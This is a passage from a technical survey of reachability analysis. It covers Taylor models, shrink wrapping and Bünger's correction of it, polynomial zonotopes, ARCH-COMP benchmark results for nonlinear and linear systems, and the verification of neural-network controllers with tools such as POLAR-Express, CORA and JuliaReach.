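2 + 4a + a²/2 + [−0.2, 0.2] and 1 + 3b + ab + [−0.1, 0.1],

with a and b between −1 and 1. Dividing by the linear coefficients, 4 and 3, reduces the remainders to at most ±0.05. Makino and Berz's formula for the enlargement factor in n variables is

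q = 1 + d/((1 − (n − 1)t)(1 − s)),

where d bounds the scaled remainders, s the scaled nonlinear terms and t their slopes. Here s and t are both 1/3, so q is 1.1125. Multiplying every coefficient except the constants by 1.1125 gives a set that contains the original one, with no remainder.

Starting the next step from a larger set can give a tighter result. Bünger (2017), in *Shrink wrapping for Taylor models revisited*, explains the benefit with the model x + [−0.1, 0.1], where x lies between −1 and 1. Squaring this with Taylor model arithmetic gives the range [−0.21, 1.21], because the arithmetic treats the remainder's two occurrences as independent. Shrink wrapping first turns the model into 1.1x, whose square has the correct range, [0, 1.21].

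For linear systems, shrink wrapping works like the parallelepiped method and fails when that method does. Preconditioning avoids this by splitting the Taylor model into an inner and an outer part. The inner part expresses new coordinates in terms of a and b, and the outer part expresses u and v in terms of those. Time affects only the outer part, so the computer integrates only that. After each step, it chooses new perpendicular axes by the QR method, makes them the outer part, and moves the nonlinear terms and the remainder into the inner part.

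The outer part must cover every value that the inner part can take, for the same reason that substituting cos x into eˣ needed a check. The computer therefore encloses the new coordinates in a box, which adds some excess. In the example with u' = v, the remainder for u after two steps is 2.7 times as wide with preconditioning as without it, and the benefit appears only after more steps.

Neher and colleagues tested all three versions on linear systems with three variables, starting every variable in an interval 0.002 wide. The table gives the width of the first variable's interval at time 100.

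| System | Naive | With shrink wrapping | With QR preconditioning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contraction | 7 × 10²² | 3 × 10¹¹¹ | 0.0017 |
| Rotation | 2 × 10³⁷ | 0.0030 | 0.0030 |
| Contraction and rotation | 2 × 10⁴⁴ | 3 × 10¹⁰⁷ | 0.0027 |

The naive method's failure on the contracting system was unexpected, since axis-aligned boxes handle that system well. AWA's QR method gave the same intervals as preconditioned Taylor models on all three systems, so the polynomials added no accuracy here, and their advantage appears only when the system is nonlinear.

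COSY can also combine shrink wrapping with blunting, which widens the angles between the edges of a parallelepiped that has become too sharp. A blunting factor ε sets how much they widen. Nedialkov and colleagues show that, for m variables, the inverse of the blunted matrix magnifies errors by at most (1 + 1/ε)(2 + 1/ε)^(m−1). With ε = 1, this bound is 486 for six variables and about 2 × 10¹¹ for 24. The actual magnification can be far smaller, but the guarantee weakens exponentially with dimension, which does not happen with the QR method.

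### A flaw in the shrink-wrapping theorem

Bünger disproved a theorem, published by Makino and Berz in 2003, that the enlarged polynomial always contains the original set. In their proof, Makino and Berz argued that multiplying a set by a factor above 1 moves its boundary outward along every axis. This is true of a box centred at zero, but not of every curved set.

In one of his counterexamples, x₁ and x₂ range from −1 to 1, and the set consists of the points (x₁, x₂ + 0.24x₁² − 0.99) plus a remainder of ±0.0052. The formula gives an enlargement factor of 2. Setting x₁ = x₂ = 1 shows that the original set contains (1, 0.25). In the doubled set, a point with first coordinate 1 must come from x₁ = 0.5, so its second coordinate is at most 2(1 + 0.06 − 0.99) = 0.14. The doubled set therefore misses (1, 0.25), so an analysis that continued from it could overlook reachable states.

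The nonlinear terms in this example are large, but Bünger also gives a family of counterexamples in which they and the remainder can be arbitrarily small. He corrects the method by enlarging the range of the variables instead of the polynomial's values, replacing p(x) with p(qx). The simplest version of his theorem requires all slopes of the nonlinear part to be below 1/n in n dimensions, or about 0.04 for a robot arm with a 24-dimensional state. A refined version uses a separate factor for each variable and gives much better results.

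The error went uncorrected for 14 years in a method meant to provide proofs. Bünger's counterexamples concern the theorem and do not show that any published enclosure was wrong, but runs that relied on the original shrink wrapping need further checking before they count as proofs.

### The claim of practical elimination

In 2002, Neumaier quoted Berz's claim that Taylor models lead to a "practical elimination of the wrapping effect" and called it unfounded because it rested on no theory and very few examples. He argued that the polynomial does not reduce wrapping in the remainder, and that this wrapping can magnify even rounding errors exponentially.

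He accepted that Taylor models can drastically reduce the wrapping caused by nonlinearity, because they don't have to enclose a curved set in a parallelepiped. He also accepted reports that, combined with shrink wrapping, they worked extremely well on volume-preserving systems that are stable along the whole trajectory. He presented this as a conjecture, without proof. But he expected shrink wrapping to fail on volume-preserving systems that are unstable along part of the trajectory, where one direction stretches while another contracts.

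Tests on linear systems by Neher and colleagues three years later supported his argument about the remainder. Without extra measures, the remainder grew explosively on all three systems, and shrink wrapping controlled it only for the pure rotation. Preconditioning answered much of the objection, but it used Lohner's rotating axes, a technique from traditional interval methods. The claim of practical elimination therefore fits some nonlinear systems when Taylor models are combined with preconditioning, but it does not fit Taylor models alone.

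Neumaier also complained that Berz and Makino had not published enough detail for others to check that their long integrations were rigorous, though he noted that later lectures supplied much of what was missing. Bünger's discovery shows that it was reasonable to ask for this detail.

### The orbit of an asteroid

The best-known test of Taylor models is the orbit of 1997 XF11, a near-Earth asteroid. In the early comparisons that Neumaier reports, COSY followed a detailed model of the solar system for ten years, while AWA managed only one year of a much simpler model with the Sun and the asteroid. Makino then tuned both programs carefully, and AWA completed about three orbits. COSY's overestimation per orbit was about 1,000 times smaller than AWA's, but COSY took about 60 times as much computing time.

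Bünger gives a fuller comparison on the simpler model, which has six variables, three for position and three for velocity. The starting position is uncertain by ±0.5 × 10⁻⁷ astronomical units, or about 7 kilometres, along each axis. Ingo Eble ran AWA, COSY and his own program RIOT, which uses the original shrink wrapping. Bünger added his program verifyode, which uses the corrected shrink wrapping without preconditioning. The widths in the table are for the first position coordinate.

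| Program | Width after 2.75 years | Width after 5.5 years | Run time for 5.5 years | Horizon reached |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AWA | 4.6 × 10⁻⁵ | 8.9 × 10⁻⁴ | 5 s | 7.44 years |
| COSY, shrink wrapping only | 1.9 × 10⁻⁴ | failed | – | under 5.5 years |
| COSY, QR preconditioning and blunting | 4.9 × 10⁻⁵ | 1.5 × 10⁻⁴ | 3,427 s | at least 23 years |
| RIOT | 4.1 × 10⁻⁵ | 8.6 × 10⁻³ | 111,640 s | at least 5.5 years |
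| verifyode | 4.3 × 10⁻⁵ | 1.2 × 10⁻⁴ | 7,467 s | about 7.64 years |

Bünger used a newer computer than Eble, so verifyode's run time is not directly comparable with the others. AWA ran about 650 times faster than preconditioned COSY, but its bound after 5.5 years was six times as wide.

Kepler's third law gives a rough estimate of how much of this width is true growth. The uncertainty in the starting velocity makes the orbital period uncertain by about two parts in a million either way, so after 5.5 years the asteroid may be up to about six minutes early or late. At its speed then, this gives a width of roughly 1.2 × 10⁻⁴. By this estimate, verifyode's bound has almost no excess width, preconditioned COSY's is about 20% too wide, AWA's is about seven times too wide, and RIOT's is about 70 times too wide.

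The true width grows roughly linearly with time here because small errors in the period accumulate from one orbit to the next. Growth beyond the true width therefore determines how far each program can integrate. A tight bound at 5.5 years also poorly predicts that horizon. Verifyode had the tightest bound but broke down about two years later, while preconditioned COSY continued for at least another 17.

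Wide starting sets are also difficult for AWA. In a predator-prey model, Bünger started the two populations from intervals of width 0.1 around 1 and 3. AWA could not complete one cycle. COSY with preconditioning and blunting completed it in 7 seconds, with final widths of 0.42 and 0.11.

### The number of coefficients

All these examples have six variables or fewer. A full polynomial of degree d in n variables has C(n + d, d) coefficients, the number of ways to choose d items from n + d.

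| Variables | Degree 2 | Degree 4 | Degree 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6 | 15 | 66 |
| 6 | 28 | 210 | 8,008 |
| 12 | 91 | 1,820 | 646,646 |
| 24 | 325 | 20,475 | 131 million |
| 100 | 5,151 | 4,598,126 | 4.7 × 10¹³ |

Every state variable needs its own polynomial. For 100 variables and degree 4, the polynomials have about 460 million coefficients in total, which take up 3.7 gigabytes. Multiplying two of the polynomials takes about 70 million coefficient multiplications, even if the computer skips terms above degree 4. Time is an additional variable during each time step.

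For a fixed degree d, the number of coefficients grows in proportion to nᵈ once n is large. This is much slower than the exponential growth of splitting, and many coefficients may be zero if each variable depends on only a few others. But if the degree has to rise with the dimension, the number of coefficients grows exponentially too. Hoefkens, Berz and Makino had claimed that Taylor models offer a cure for the curse of dimensionality. The global optimisation tests that made Neumaier sceptical did not follow a system over time, so they provide little evidence about how the required degree grows with the horizon.

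A higher-degree Taylor form helps most when large terms cancel. Neumaier's example is 1/(1 + x) + 1/(1 − x) − 2/(1 − x²), which is always zero. For x between −0.1 and 0.1, interval arithmetic bounds it to within about ±0.2, a centred form to within ±0.04, and a Taylor form of degree 3 to within about ±0.0002. For 1/(1 − x) − 1/(2 − x), which has little cancellation, a Taylor form of any degree gives a range only about 8% narrower than a centred form.

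Raising the degree can make the bounds worse. The Taylor series of 1/(1 + x + 100x²) around zero converges only for x between −0.1 and 0.1. Its terms do not shrink at the ends of this range, so the bounds over the whole interval get worse as the degree rises. In a reachability calculation, a set that has grown beyond the region where the series converges has to be split into smaller pieces, because no degree will make the remainder small.

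### Sparse polynomial zonotopes

Kochdumper and Althoff (2019), in *Sparse Polynomial Zonotopes*, combine the curved sets of Taylor models with the generators of zonotopes. One of their examples is the set of all points

(4, 4) + (2, 0)α₁ + (1, 2)α₂ + (2, 2)α₁³α₂ + (1, 0)β₁,

where α₁, α₂ and β₁ range from −1 to 1. The factors α₁ and α₂ each appear in more than one term, so they record dependence as the variables of a Taylor model do. The factor β₁ appears once, like part of a remainder. Any set that a Taylor model describes can be converted exactly into this form.

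Sparse polynomial zonotopes store only the terms that occur. For the product of 19 factors and the tenth power of a twentieth, they store one generator. An earlier version of polynomial zonotopes stored a generator for every possible combination of 20 factors up to degree 10, a total of 30,045,015 generators. The sparse version also needs no fixed maximum degree.

To propagate the set, the algorithm replaces the system's equations with their Taylor expansion, for example to second order, and treats the expansion's error as an additional disturbance. The size of this error depends on the reachable set during the time step, which also depends on the error. The algorithm therefore starts with an estimate of the error set and enlarges it until it contains the error calculated from that estimate. This took one to three attempts in the tests.

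Every step adds terms, so the algorithm has to reduce their number. With the suggested setting, it keeps at most 50 generators per dimension, or 1,200 for the robot arm. It encloses the smallest terms in a zonotope, which turns them into independent generators and discards their dependence on the original uncertainties. Once the independent generators take up too much of the set, the algorithm encloses them in new generators whose factors it can track in later steps. Like shrink wrapping, this adds some over-approximation at first to reduce it later.

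The cap keeps the computing time for each operation polynomial in the dimension, but it does not limit how much accuracy the pruning loses. Kochdumper and Althoff report that on four numerical examples their method substantially reduced wrapping and could take much less computing time than ordinary zonotopes. Ordinary zonotopes are convex, so they can follow a curved set closely only if the algorithm splits the set.

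The same representation helps with linear systems whose coefficients are uncertain. *Reachability Analysis for Linear Systems with Uncertain Parameters using Polynomial Zonotopes* (Huang, Luo and colleagues, 2024) illustrates the problem with a car whose turning rate is constant but unknown. The car's reachable set is curved because each turning rate leads to a different arc. The paper's method keeps the turning rate as a shared factor throughout the calculation, whereas earlier methods computed convex enclosures. On two benchmarks, including a nine-dimensional model of a vehicle platoon, it gave tighter sets than other leading methods.

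The problem is still hard. Multiplying a set with h generators by a matrix with w uncertain parameters produces h + w + hw generators, so even one parameter more than doubles the number before the computer merges identical terms. If every exponent is 0 or 1, the largest value in any direction occurs where every factor is −1 or 1, but 20 factors have about a million such combinations. Huang and colleagues provide an optimisation algorithm for this case and report that it scales better than existing methods.

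Flow*, introduced by Xin Chen, Erika Ábrahám and Sriram Sankaranarayanan in 2013, also uses Taylor models and handles nonlinear systems that switch between several laws of motion. At each switch, the tool must enclose the part of the curved set that meets the switching condition, which can add over-approximation error that the polynomials alone would have avoided.

Recent progress on ordinary zonotopes may also benefit polynomial zonotopes. Kochdumper and Althoff's pruning step can use any method of zonotope order reduction, so it could use the 2026 RAZeR method. However, RAZeR predicts only the next linear map, and a polynomial zonotope would also require predicting how the nonlinear terms will act on the excess.

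## What tool competitions have measured on physical models

Most of the results so far come from researchers who tested their own methods on problems they chose. The closest thing to a controlled comparison is ARCH-COMP, a friendly competition that the workshop Applied Verification for Continuous and Hybrid Systems has organised every year since 2017. It has separate categories for nonlinear systems, linear systems and systems with neural-network controllers. Krsmanović and colleagues took models from it for their RAZeR tests.

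The newest reports, both titled *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report*, date from July 2026. Geretti, Alexandre dit Sandretto and colleagues (2026) compare six tools on seven benchmarks for nonlinear systems. Althoff, Carraro and colleagues (2026) compare two tools on eight benchmarks for linear systems.

### Shared problems and separate tuning

A benchmark consists of a system's equations, an initial set, a horizon and a property to prove. Each team chooses its tool's settings, such as the time step, the zonotope order and the number of pieces to split the initial set into. The teams report run times and, for a few models, the width of the final set. The code is public, and independent evaluators check that the results are repeatable. The tools' developers select the benchmarks together, and the reports do not rank the tools.

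Run times are only roughly comparable. From 2017 to 2019, teams in the nonlinear category used their own computers, while everything in the 2026 linear category ran on one machine. The reported times also exclude the hours experts spend finding good settings.

Four of the six nonlinear tools in 2026 compute the reachable set step by step. Ariadne and JuliaReach use Taylor expansions, CORA uses zonotopes and polynomial zonotopes, and DynIbex uses affine arithmetic. Of the other two, KeYmaera X is a theorem prover, and PRoTECT searches for a barrier certificate, a function that separates the states the system can reach from the unsafe ones.

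### The Laub-Loomis model at three initial sizes

The Laub-Loomis model describes enzyme activity with seven variables. Each variable starts in an interval of the same width, and the horizon is 20 units of time. The property concerns the fourth variable, x₄, which starts near 2.4 and must stay below 4.5, or below 5 for the widest initial set. Geretti and colleagues report these results for the tools that follow the set:

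| Tool | Final width of x₄, initial width 0.02 | Initial width 0.1 | Initial width 0.2 | Run times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JuliaReach | 0.003 | 0.019 | 0.031 | 1.1 s, 0.7 s, 0.9 s |
| CORA | 0.004 | 0.042 | 0.060 | 9.3 s, 17 s, 248 s |
| Ariadne | 0.004 | 0.029 | 0.21 | 24 s, 99 s, 299 s |
| DynIbex | 0.01 | 0.40 | 2.07 | 12 s, 29 s, 1,820 s |

JuliaReach's final widths are between 15% and 19% of the initial widths for all three sizes of initial set. The true range of x₄ therefore shrinks over the horizon, and JuliaReach's final bound scales roughly with the size of the initial set. JuliaReach computed these bounds with polynomials of degree 1 in the initial uncertainties, so this model did not require the large polynomials that make Taylor models computationally demanding in many dimensions.

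The true width is at most JuliaReach's, so any width beyond that is excess. For the widest initial set, the excess is at least 0.03 for CORA, 0.18 for Ariadne and 2.04 for DynIbex. For the narrowest, all four widths are within 0.007 of each other.

DynIbex's bound grows most steeply with the width of the initial set. When the initial set became five times wider, the final set became 40 times wider, even though the team had tightened the error tolerance. Then doubling the initial width made the final set another five times wider, even though the team had split the initial set 64 times. Nonlinear errors grow with the square of the set's width and compound from step to step.

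Splitting the initial set into smaller boxes would restore the accuracy, but this is impractical in seven dimensions. Covering the widest initial set with boxes the size of the narrowest would take ten boxes per axis, so DynIbex would have to run ten million times. At 12 seconds per run, this would take nearly four years on one machine.

CORA's developers used linearisation for the two smaller sets and switched to a higher-order polynomial approximation to handle the largest. The final width then rose by only 43%, but the run took about 15 times as long.

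*ARCH-COMP19 Category Report* (Immler, Althoff and colleagues, 2019) includes tests of Isabelle/HOL-ODE-Numerics, a tool whose algorithms have machine-checked correctness proofs. With an initial width of 0.1, the tool reached the full horizon with a final width of 0.45. With an initial width of 0.2, it lost precision from time 7 onwards, and the report gives the final width as infinite.

Two years earlier, the tool had handled the widest set in 20 minutes (Chen, Althoff and Immler, 2017, *ARCH-COMP17 Category Report*). That run had split the initial set many times. The tool's developer then dropped this case because the splitting was too inefficient, according to *ARCH-COMP18 Category Report* (Immler, Althoff and colleagues, 2018). The 2019 breakdown came from a run without splitting.

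### Oscillators and a quadrotor

The van der Pol oscillator has two variables, and its trajectories settle into a repeating cycle. The competition's horizon of 7 covers about one cycle. In 2019 the organisers added a second version with a sharper cycle by raising a parameter μ from 1 to 2.

DynIbex's run time rose from 16 to 653 seconds as its team increased the number of pieces from 16 to 256. Flow*, a Taylor model tool, went from 0.4 to 8.7 seconds and needed six pieces. CORA slowed only from 2.3 to 2.8 seconds because its developers placed artificial surfaces across the flow by hand. CORA collects trajectories as they cross a surface, which shrinks the set along the direction of travel. This takes little computing time, but someone has to know where to put the surfaces.

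Later editions couple two oscillators. The coupling strength is an unknown constant between 1 and 3, which counts as a fifth variable. The 2026 results vary widely:

| Tool | Run time | How the team obtained the result |
|---|---|---|
| JuliaReach | 0.4 s | full problem, no splitting reported |
| PRoTECT | 338 s | certificate valid within a numerical tolerance of 10⁻⁷ |
| CORA | 571 s | 13 pieces and two surfaces placed by hand |
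| DynIbex | 1,028 s | partial worst-case analysis with 363 simulations |
| KeYmaera X | 6 s | coupling fixed at 1 and horizon cut from 7 to 0.1 |
| Ariadne | none | too many pieces needed |

CORA's developers explain that the set it computed would have exploded without the artificial surfaces. According to the report's summary, CORA did not finish in a reasonable time, but the report's table and its description of CORA's settings contradict this. KeYmaera X's time of six seconds is not comparable with the others because its team solved a much easier problem.

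The quadrotor benchmark has 12 variables, more than any other in the early nonlinear competitions. A drone has to climb one metre within five seconds, starting with its position uncertain by ±0.4 metres and velocity by ±0.4 metres per second in every direction. In 2017, CORA took 11 seconds and Flow* took 12, while Isabelle/HOL produced no result. By 2019 all six tools solved it, in times from 1.8 seconds for Flow* to 108 for DynIbex. CORA took 4.3 seconds on the quadrotor, but 56 on the seven-variable Laub-Loomis model with its widest initial set.

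The quadrotor is easier because its 12 variables have almost none of the nonlinear interaction that makes high-dimensional problems difficult. The three angles and their turning rates all start at exactly zero. If the controller's targets for roll and pitch are also zero, these six variables never change, and the other six follow linear equations. The height then depends on only two variables, and the controller shrinks differences in them by a factor of about 200 over the five seconds.

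### Beams, heat and random linear systems

In the linear category, the clamped beam benchmark models a beam fixed at one end and pulled at the other. The model divides the beam into 100, 500 or 1,000 nodes, each with a displacement and a velocity. The load is uncertain by 1% in either direction. The tools must prove that the velocity at a point 70% of the way along the beam stays below 76 over a time horizon of 0.01. The beam has very little damping, so earlier errors fade slowly.

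Althoff and colleagues report run times with an unknown constant load and with a load that can change at any moment. Both tools solved every version.

| Variables | CORA, constant load | CORA, varying load | JuliaReach, constant load | JuliaReach, varying load |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 0.28 s | 0.40 s | 0.05 s | 1.99 s |
| 1,000 | 3.68 s | 5.38 s | 0.80 s | 70 s |
| 2,000 | 37 s | 68 s | 3.7 s | 869 s |

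For the 2,000-variable beam, JuliaReach used about 11,000 time steps with a constant load and ten million with a varying one. A linear analysis can therefore cover millions of steps in thousands of dimensions when only one velocity matters. JuliaReach took 6.5 seconds to check the varying-load case at discrete times, using about 10,000 steps, but that check does not rule out a violation between those times.

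The heat benchmark uses the same kind of model that Bak and colleagues analysed with a billion variables. Neither CORA nor JuliaReach solved the competition's largest version, which has a million variables. CORA solved the 125,000-variable version in 20 minutes, while JuliaReach took 53 minutes and covered only discrete points in time. The competition's results therefore reflect the tools that entered, and specialised software has handled larger models with weaker guarantees.

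The random benchmarks come closest to testing how a tool performs for an ordinary user. The evaluation server generates the systems, so developers cannot tune their tools to them in advance. The generator computes a reachable set with a chosen amount of over-approximation and then places unsafe states at its border, so a tool whose set is much looser will fail. CORA solved all six sizes, from 10 to 5,000 variables, each in at most 46 seconds. JuliaReach solved the systems with 10 and 50 variables but has no listed result for 500 or more. Its result at 100 variables is unclear because the table gives a time of 779 seconds but the notes report a crash.

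### Changes since 2017

The organisers have kept the Laub-Loomis problem the same from year to year to measure progress. The table shows run times for the widest initial set, and final widths of x₄ where reported.

| Tool | 2017 | 2018 | 2019 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CORA | 63 s | 63 s | 56 s, width 0.11 | 248 s, width 0.060 |
| Flow* | 18 s | 12.7 s | 4.9 s, width 0.044 | did not enter |
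| Isabelle/HOL | 1,200 s | no result | set exploded | did not enter |
| JuliaReach | did not enter | did not enter | 3.4 s, width 0.05 | 0.9 s, width 0.031 |
| Ariadne | did not enter | did not enter | 1,317 s, width 1.96 | 299 s, width 0.21 |
| DynIbex | did not enter | did not enter | no result | 1,820 s, width 2.07 |

Most tools became faster, produced tighter bounds, or both. Ariadne improved most. Its final set is now about one-ninth as wide and takes less than a quarter of the time to compute. CORA's bound is also tighter but takes longer to compute, partly because it now adjusts its parameters automatically during the run.

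Flow*'s early results also show that much of the improvement came from reducing over-approximation error. For the narrowest initial set, Chen and colleagues reported a final remainder (the error bound) 0.020 wide. JuliaReach's later result showed that the true width of x₄ was no more than about 0.003, so Flow*'s error bound was several times the true width. The error bound fell to about 0.010 in 2018, and in 2019 Flow*'s whole final set was 0.005 wide.

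Dimension and horizon have changed much less. The largest nonlinear model had 12 variables in 2017 and has 15 in 2026. The horizon is still 7 for the oscillators and 20 for the Laub-Loomis model.

The 15-variable model is a power grid with five generators and 27 additional algebraic variables, such as voltages, that the tool must solve for at every moment. Power drops out at one connection for 0.03 seconds, and the tool has to prove that the grid returns to its initial set of states within five seconds. Unlike in the quadrotor model, all 15 variables start uncertain and interact nonlinearly. Only CORA solved the problem, in 299 seconds, using a decomposition based on knowledge of the grid to bound the linearisation error. DynIbex reached half a second of simulated time before its run time became impractical.

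The organisers have also made some problems harder without adding variables or time. In the 2019 spacecraft docking benchmark, the abort came exactly 120 minutes after the start. In the 2026 version, it can come at any time between 120 and 150 minutes. Ariadne solved the first version in 172 seconds but could not solve the second, because it had to follow too many separate sets and was unable to merge them.

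For linear systems, the 2026 organisers added harder random problems than in 2025, with up to 5,000 variables. The number of tools in this category fell from nine in 2018 (*ARCH-COMP18 Category Report*) to eight in 2020 (*ARCH-COMP20 Category Report*) and two in 2026. Progress now depends on two development teams, and there are fewer independent methods to compare.

### The limits of benchmark evidence

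In most of these systems, small excesses tend to shrink over time if the method follows the dynamics closely. The Laub-Loomis model settles to an equilibrium, controllers stabilise the quadrotor and the car in the traffic benchmark, and heat spreads out. The random linear systems are strongly stable by construction, since the real parts of their eigenvalues lie between −5 and −1. The results therefore provide little evidence about systems that keep stretching their reachable sets.

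The gearbox benchmark has only four continuous variables, but it is more sensitive to its starting position. Depending on where they start, two gears may collide several times or not at all before they mesh. The original problem allowed the starting position to vary across the full width of a gear spline, but because of this sensitivity, the competition uses position intervals only 0.0001 to 0.0003 wide. Althoff and colleagues note that a user could cover the full range by splitting it and combining the results, but the reported times of two to three seconds do not include that work.

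Expert tuning can also make a method look more robust than it is. In the Robertson benchmark, a chemical reaction with three variables, JuliaReach's developers changed the error tolerance partway through two of the three runs to save time. A user with a new system would not know in advance when to do this. Althoff and colleagues consider the random benchmarks the best guide to practical performance because most users lack the knowledge or time for such tuning, but the nonlinear category has no such benchmarks.

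Successful runs also differ in what they prove. In the traffic benchmark, disturbances can change at any moment, but JuliaReach can only treat them as unknown constants. The result it proved in 32 seconds is therefore weaker than the one CORA proved in 152.

Most benchmarks also don't let readers separate true growth from excess growth. The linear report gives no set widths, and most nonlinear benchmarks give only run times. The Robertson benchmark is an exception. Its three concentrations start at exactly known values and always add up to 1, so any width in the computed sum is excess. In the stiffest version, where some reactions are far faster than others, JuliaReach's sum was 6.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ wide after 320,181 steps, an average of about 2 × 10⁻¹⁵ per step. CORA's was 8.3 × 10⁻⁶ wide after 25,960 steps. A step-by-step method can therefore keep excess very small over hundreds of thousands of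 steps, at least in the sum of three variables with no initial uncertainty.

The selection of problems may hide further failures. In 2026, the four tools that follow the reachable set attempted seven nonlinear benchmarks and reported results for 22 of the 28 combinations. Three of the six gaps came from unsupported features, and the other three came from too many pieces, too many separate sets or excessive run time. Geretti and colleagues want every tool to be able to solve every benchmark and plan to modify the most difficult ones. This makes sense for a friendly competition, but a problem that defeats most tools may become easier in the next edition.

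## Experiments with neural-network controllers and learned world models

In the benchmarks described so far, engineers wrote the controller as a formula. An AI system usually learns its controller from data as a neural network, and it may learn its model of the environment the same way. A neural network passes numbers through layers of neurons. Each neuron computes a weighted sum of its inputs and applies a fixed activation function to the result, such as ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. A reachability tool can treat the whole network as one long formula, but each input appears in it many times, so plain interval arithmetic gives wide bounds.

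### Why a box around the controller's output is not enough

A controller and the plant, the physical system it steers, form a closed loop. In most benchmarks the network reads the state at regular intervals and holds its chosen action constant until the next reading. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *POLAR-Express*, set out the procedure that most tools repeat at every control step:

1. Enclose all the actions that the network could choose for states in the current set.
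2. Enclose all the states that the plant could pass through under these actions before the next reading.
3. Start again from the enclosure at the end of the interval.

Early tools combined existing software, using interval bounds for the network and a standard reachability method for the plant. The combination is sound because each part is, but it discards the information about which action corresponds to which state.

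Suppose x is a vehicle's distance from the centre of its lane, and the controller removes half of it at each step, so that x' = x − 0.5x. If x starts between −1 and 1, it is between −0.5 and 0.5 one step later, so the true width falls from 2 to 1. A tool that boxes the controller's output keeps only the range of the correction, [−0.5, 0.5]. Adding this interval to [−1, 1] gives [−1.5, 1.5], so the computed width grows from 2 to 3. The computed set includes the case where a vehicle at the right edge of the lane steers further right, which this controller never does. After ten steps, the true width is 0.002 and the computed width is 115.

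The tool treats the feedback as an independent disturbance, so stronger feedback makes the bound worse. If the controller removes 90% of the error at each step, the true width shrinks tenfold per step while the computed width almost doubles. Splitting is again a poor remedy, because offsetting ten steps of growth takes 58 pieces per variable, or about 38 billion pieces for six variables.

Describing the state and the action with the same symbol fixes this. If x = ε, the action is −0.5ε and the new state is exactly 0.5ε. A real network is not exactly linear, so the tool also needs an error interval. If the tool can show that the action always lies within 0.02 of −0.5x, a bound of r on |x| becomes 0.5r + 0.02 after one step. Over repeated steps the bound converges to 0.04, so it stays useful over any horizon.

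### Enclosures that keep the link

POLAR-Express finds such descriptions by passing Taylor models through the network one layer at a time. The weighted sums are linear and easy to handle, so the error comes from the activation functions, which the tool replaces with polynomials. For a ReLU neuron whose input lies between −1 and 1, the line 0.25 + 0.5x is within 0.25 of the true output, and the quadratic ((x + 1)/2)² − 0.125 is within 0.125. If the input cannot change sign, ReLU is linear over the whole range and adds no error. Wide sets therefore add more error, because more neurons can have inputs of either sign.

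POLAR-Express stores each remainder together with the product of the matrices applied to it, and computes a box only after the last layer. This avoids the wrapping inside the network that would result from multiplying the remainders by each layer's weights as intervals. It is the same idea as using |T^k| in place of |T|^k. The extra work grows with the square of the number of layers.

Wang and colleagues tested seven tools on 29 combinations of problem and network, with two to 12 variables. POLAR-Express settled all 29. They also paired α,β-CROWN, a leading tool for bounding networks on their own, with Flow* for the plant, passing only the range of the actions to Flow*. This pair settled two cases, both by showing that the property fails. α,β-CROWN's bounds on the networks alone were fairly tight, so most of the over-approximation error came from discarding how the actions depend on the state.

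The hardest case was a quadrotor with 12 variables and a three-layer network with 64 neurons per layer. POLAR-Express solved it in about nine minutes. The α,β-CROWN pair failed after three control steps, and NNV failed after one. JuliaReach's set exploded after 25 steps. Verisig 2.0, which also uses Taylor models for the whole loop, ran for five hours without completing a step. CORA's sets failed to contain some of the simulated trajectories, which is worse than a loose bound because a tool with this error could certify an unsafe system.

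POLAR-Express's developers ran this comparison themselves, but say they tuned the other tools for each problem. They class CORA and JuliaReach with the tools that compute only ranges, because neither expresses the current state as a function of the initial state. Both still solved many of the smaller cases. CORA's polynomial zonotopes and JuliaReach's combination of zonotopes and Taylor models retain more of the dependence than a box does.

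The developers of α,β-CROWN have since built CROWN-Reach, which bounds the network's output with linear functions and inserts them symbolically into Flow*'s Taylor models. In 2023, the range-only pair was still inconclusive after 583 seconds on a satellite-style attitude-control problem with six variables. CROWN-Reach verified the 2026 competition's version, which has a network of the same size, in 3.2 seconds. The machines differed, but that cannot explain why only CROWN-Reach reached a proof.

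### The 2026 competition results

Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues (2026) report the latest ARCH-COMP results for neural-network controllers, covering four tools and 12 benchmarks on the same hardware. The table covers eight problems and three of the tools. The network column gives hidden layers times neurons per layer, and the number of control steps is the horizon divided by the time between readings.

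| Problem | Variables | Network | Control steps | CORA | CROWN-Reach | JuliaReach |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise control | 6 | 5 × 20 | 50 | 3.2 s | 2.9 s | 0.5 s |
| Attitude control | 6 | 3 × 64 | 30 | 5.2 s | 3.2 s | 7.2 s |
| Unicycle | 4 | 1 × 500 | 50 | 8.0 s | 10.5 s | 7.1 s, 21 pieces |
| Navigation, standard training | 4 | 2 × 64 | 30 | 412 s, with splitting | 135 s, 640 pieces | no proof |
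| Navigation, robust training | 4 | 2 × 64 | 30 | 2.3 s | 22 s, 25 pieces | 7.6 s |
| Quadrotor | 12 | 3 × 64 | 50 | 33 s | 3,466 s, 1,024 pieces | no proof |
| Spacecraft docking | 4 | 2 × 256 | 40 | no proof | no proof | no proof |
| Cart and pole | 4 | not stated | 500 | 227 s, smaller initial set | no proof | no proof |

The quadrotor starts with the same uncertainty as the one in the nonlinear category. The conventional controller there could hold roll and pitch at exactly zero, but a trained network is unlikely to, so the 12 variables can interact. CORA still needed only 33 seconds, while JuliaReach could prove the property only for starting ranges 100 times narrower. Covering the full set with boxes of that size would take 10¹² runs of about ten seconds each, or roughly 300,000 years on one machine.

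No tool solved the docking problem, in which a spacecraft's speed must stay below a limit that falls as it nears its target. Sasaki and colleagues attribute this to the curved boundary of the unsafe set, but that cannot fully explain it, because CORA's reachable set exploded, and the computed set does not depend on the safety property. The safety margin is also very small. By the benchmark's equations, the craft may start at a speed of 0.396 where the limit is 0.403. JuliaReach did prove safety when the range of starting velocities was halved, which leaves a margin of about 0.2.

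A docking problem in the 2023 tests was much easier, even though it ran for 120 control steps, because its initial set was small. The starting position was uncertain by only 2 units along each axis, compared with 36 in the competition, and the starting velocity was known exactly. POLAR-Express, CORA and JuliaReach all verified it in under a minute.

The cart-and-pole problem has the longest horizon, with 500 readings in ten seconds. Each reading adds a new enclosure of the network, and Sasaki and colleagues suspect that most tools fail because the readings are so frequent. CORA succeeded with the initial range of each of the four variables reduced to 40% of its original width, which leaves 2.6% of the original volume.

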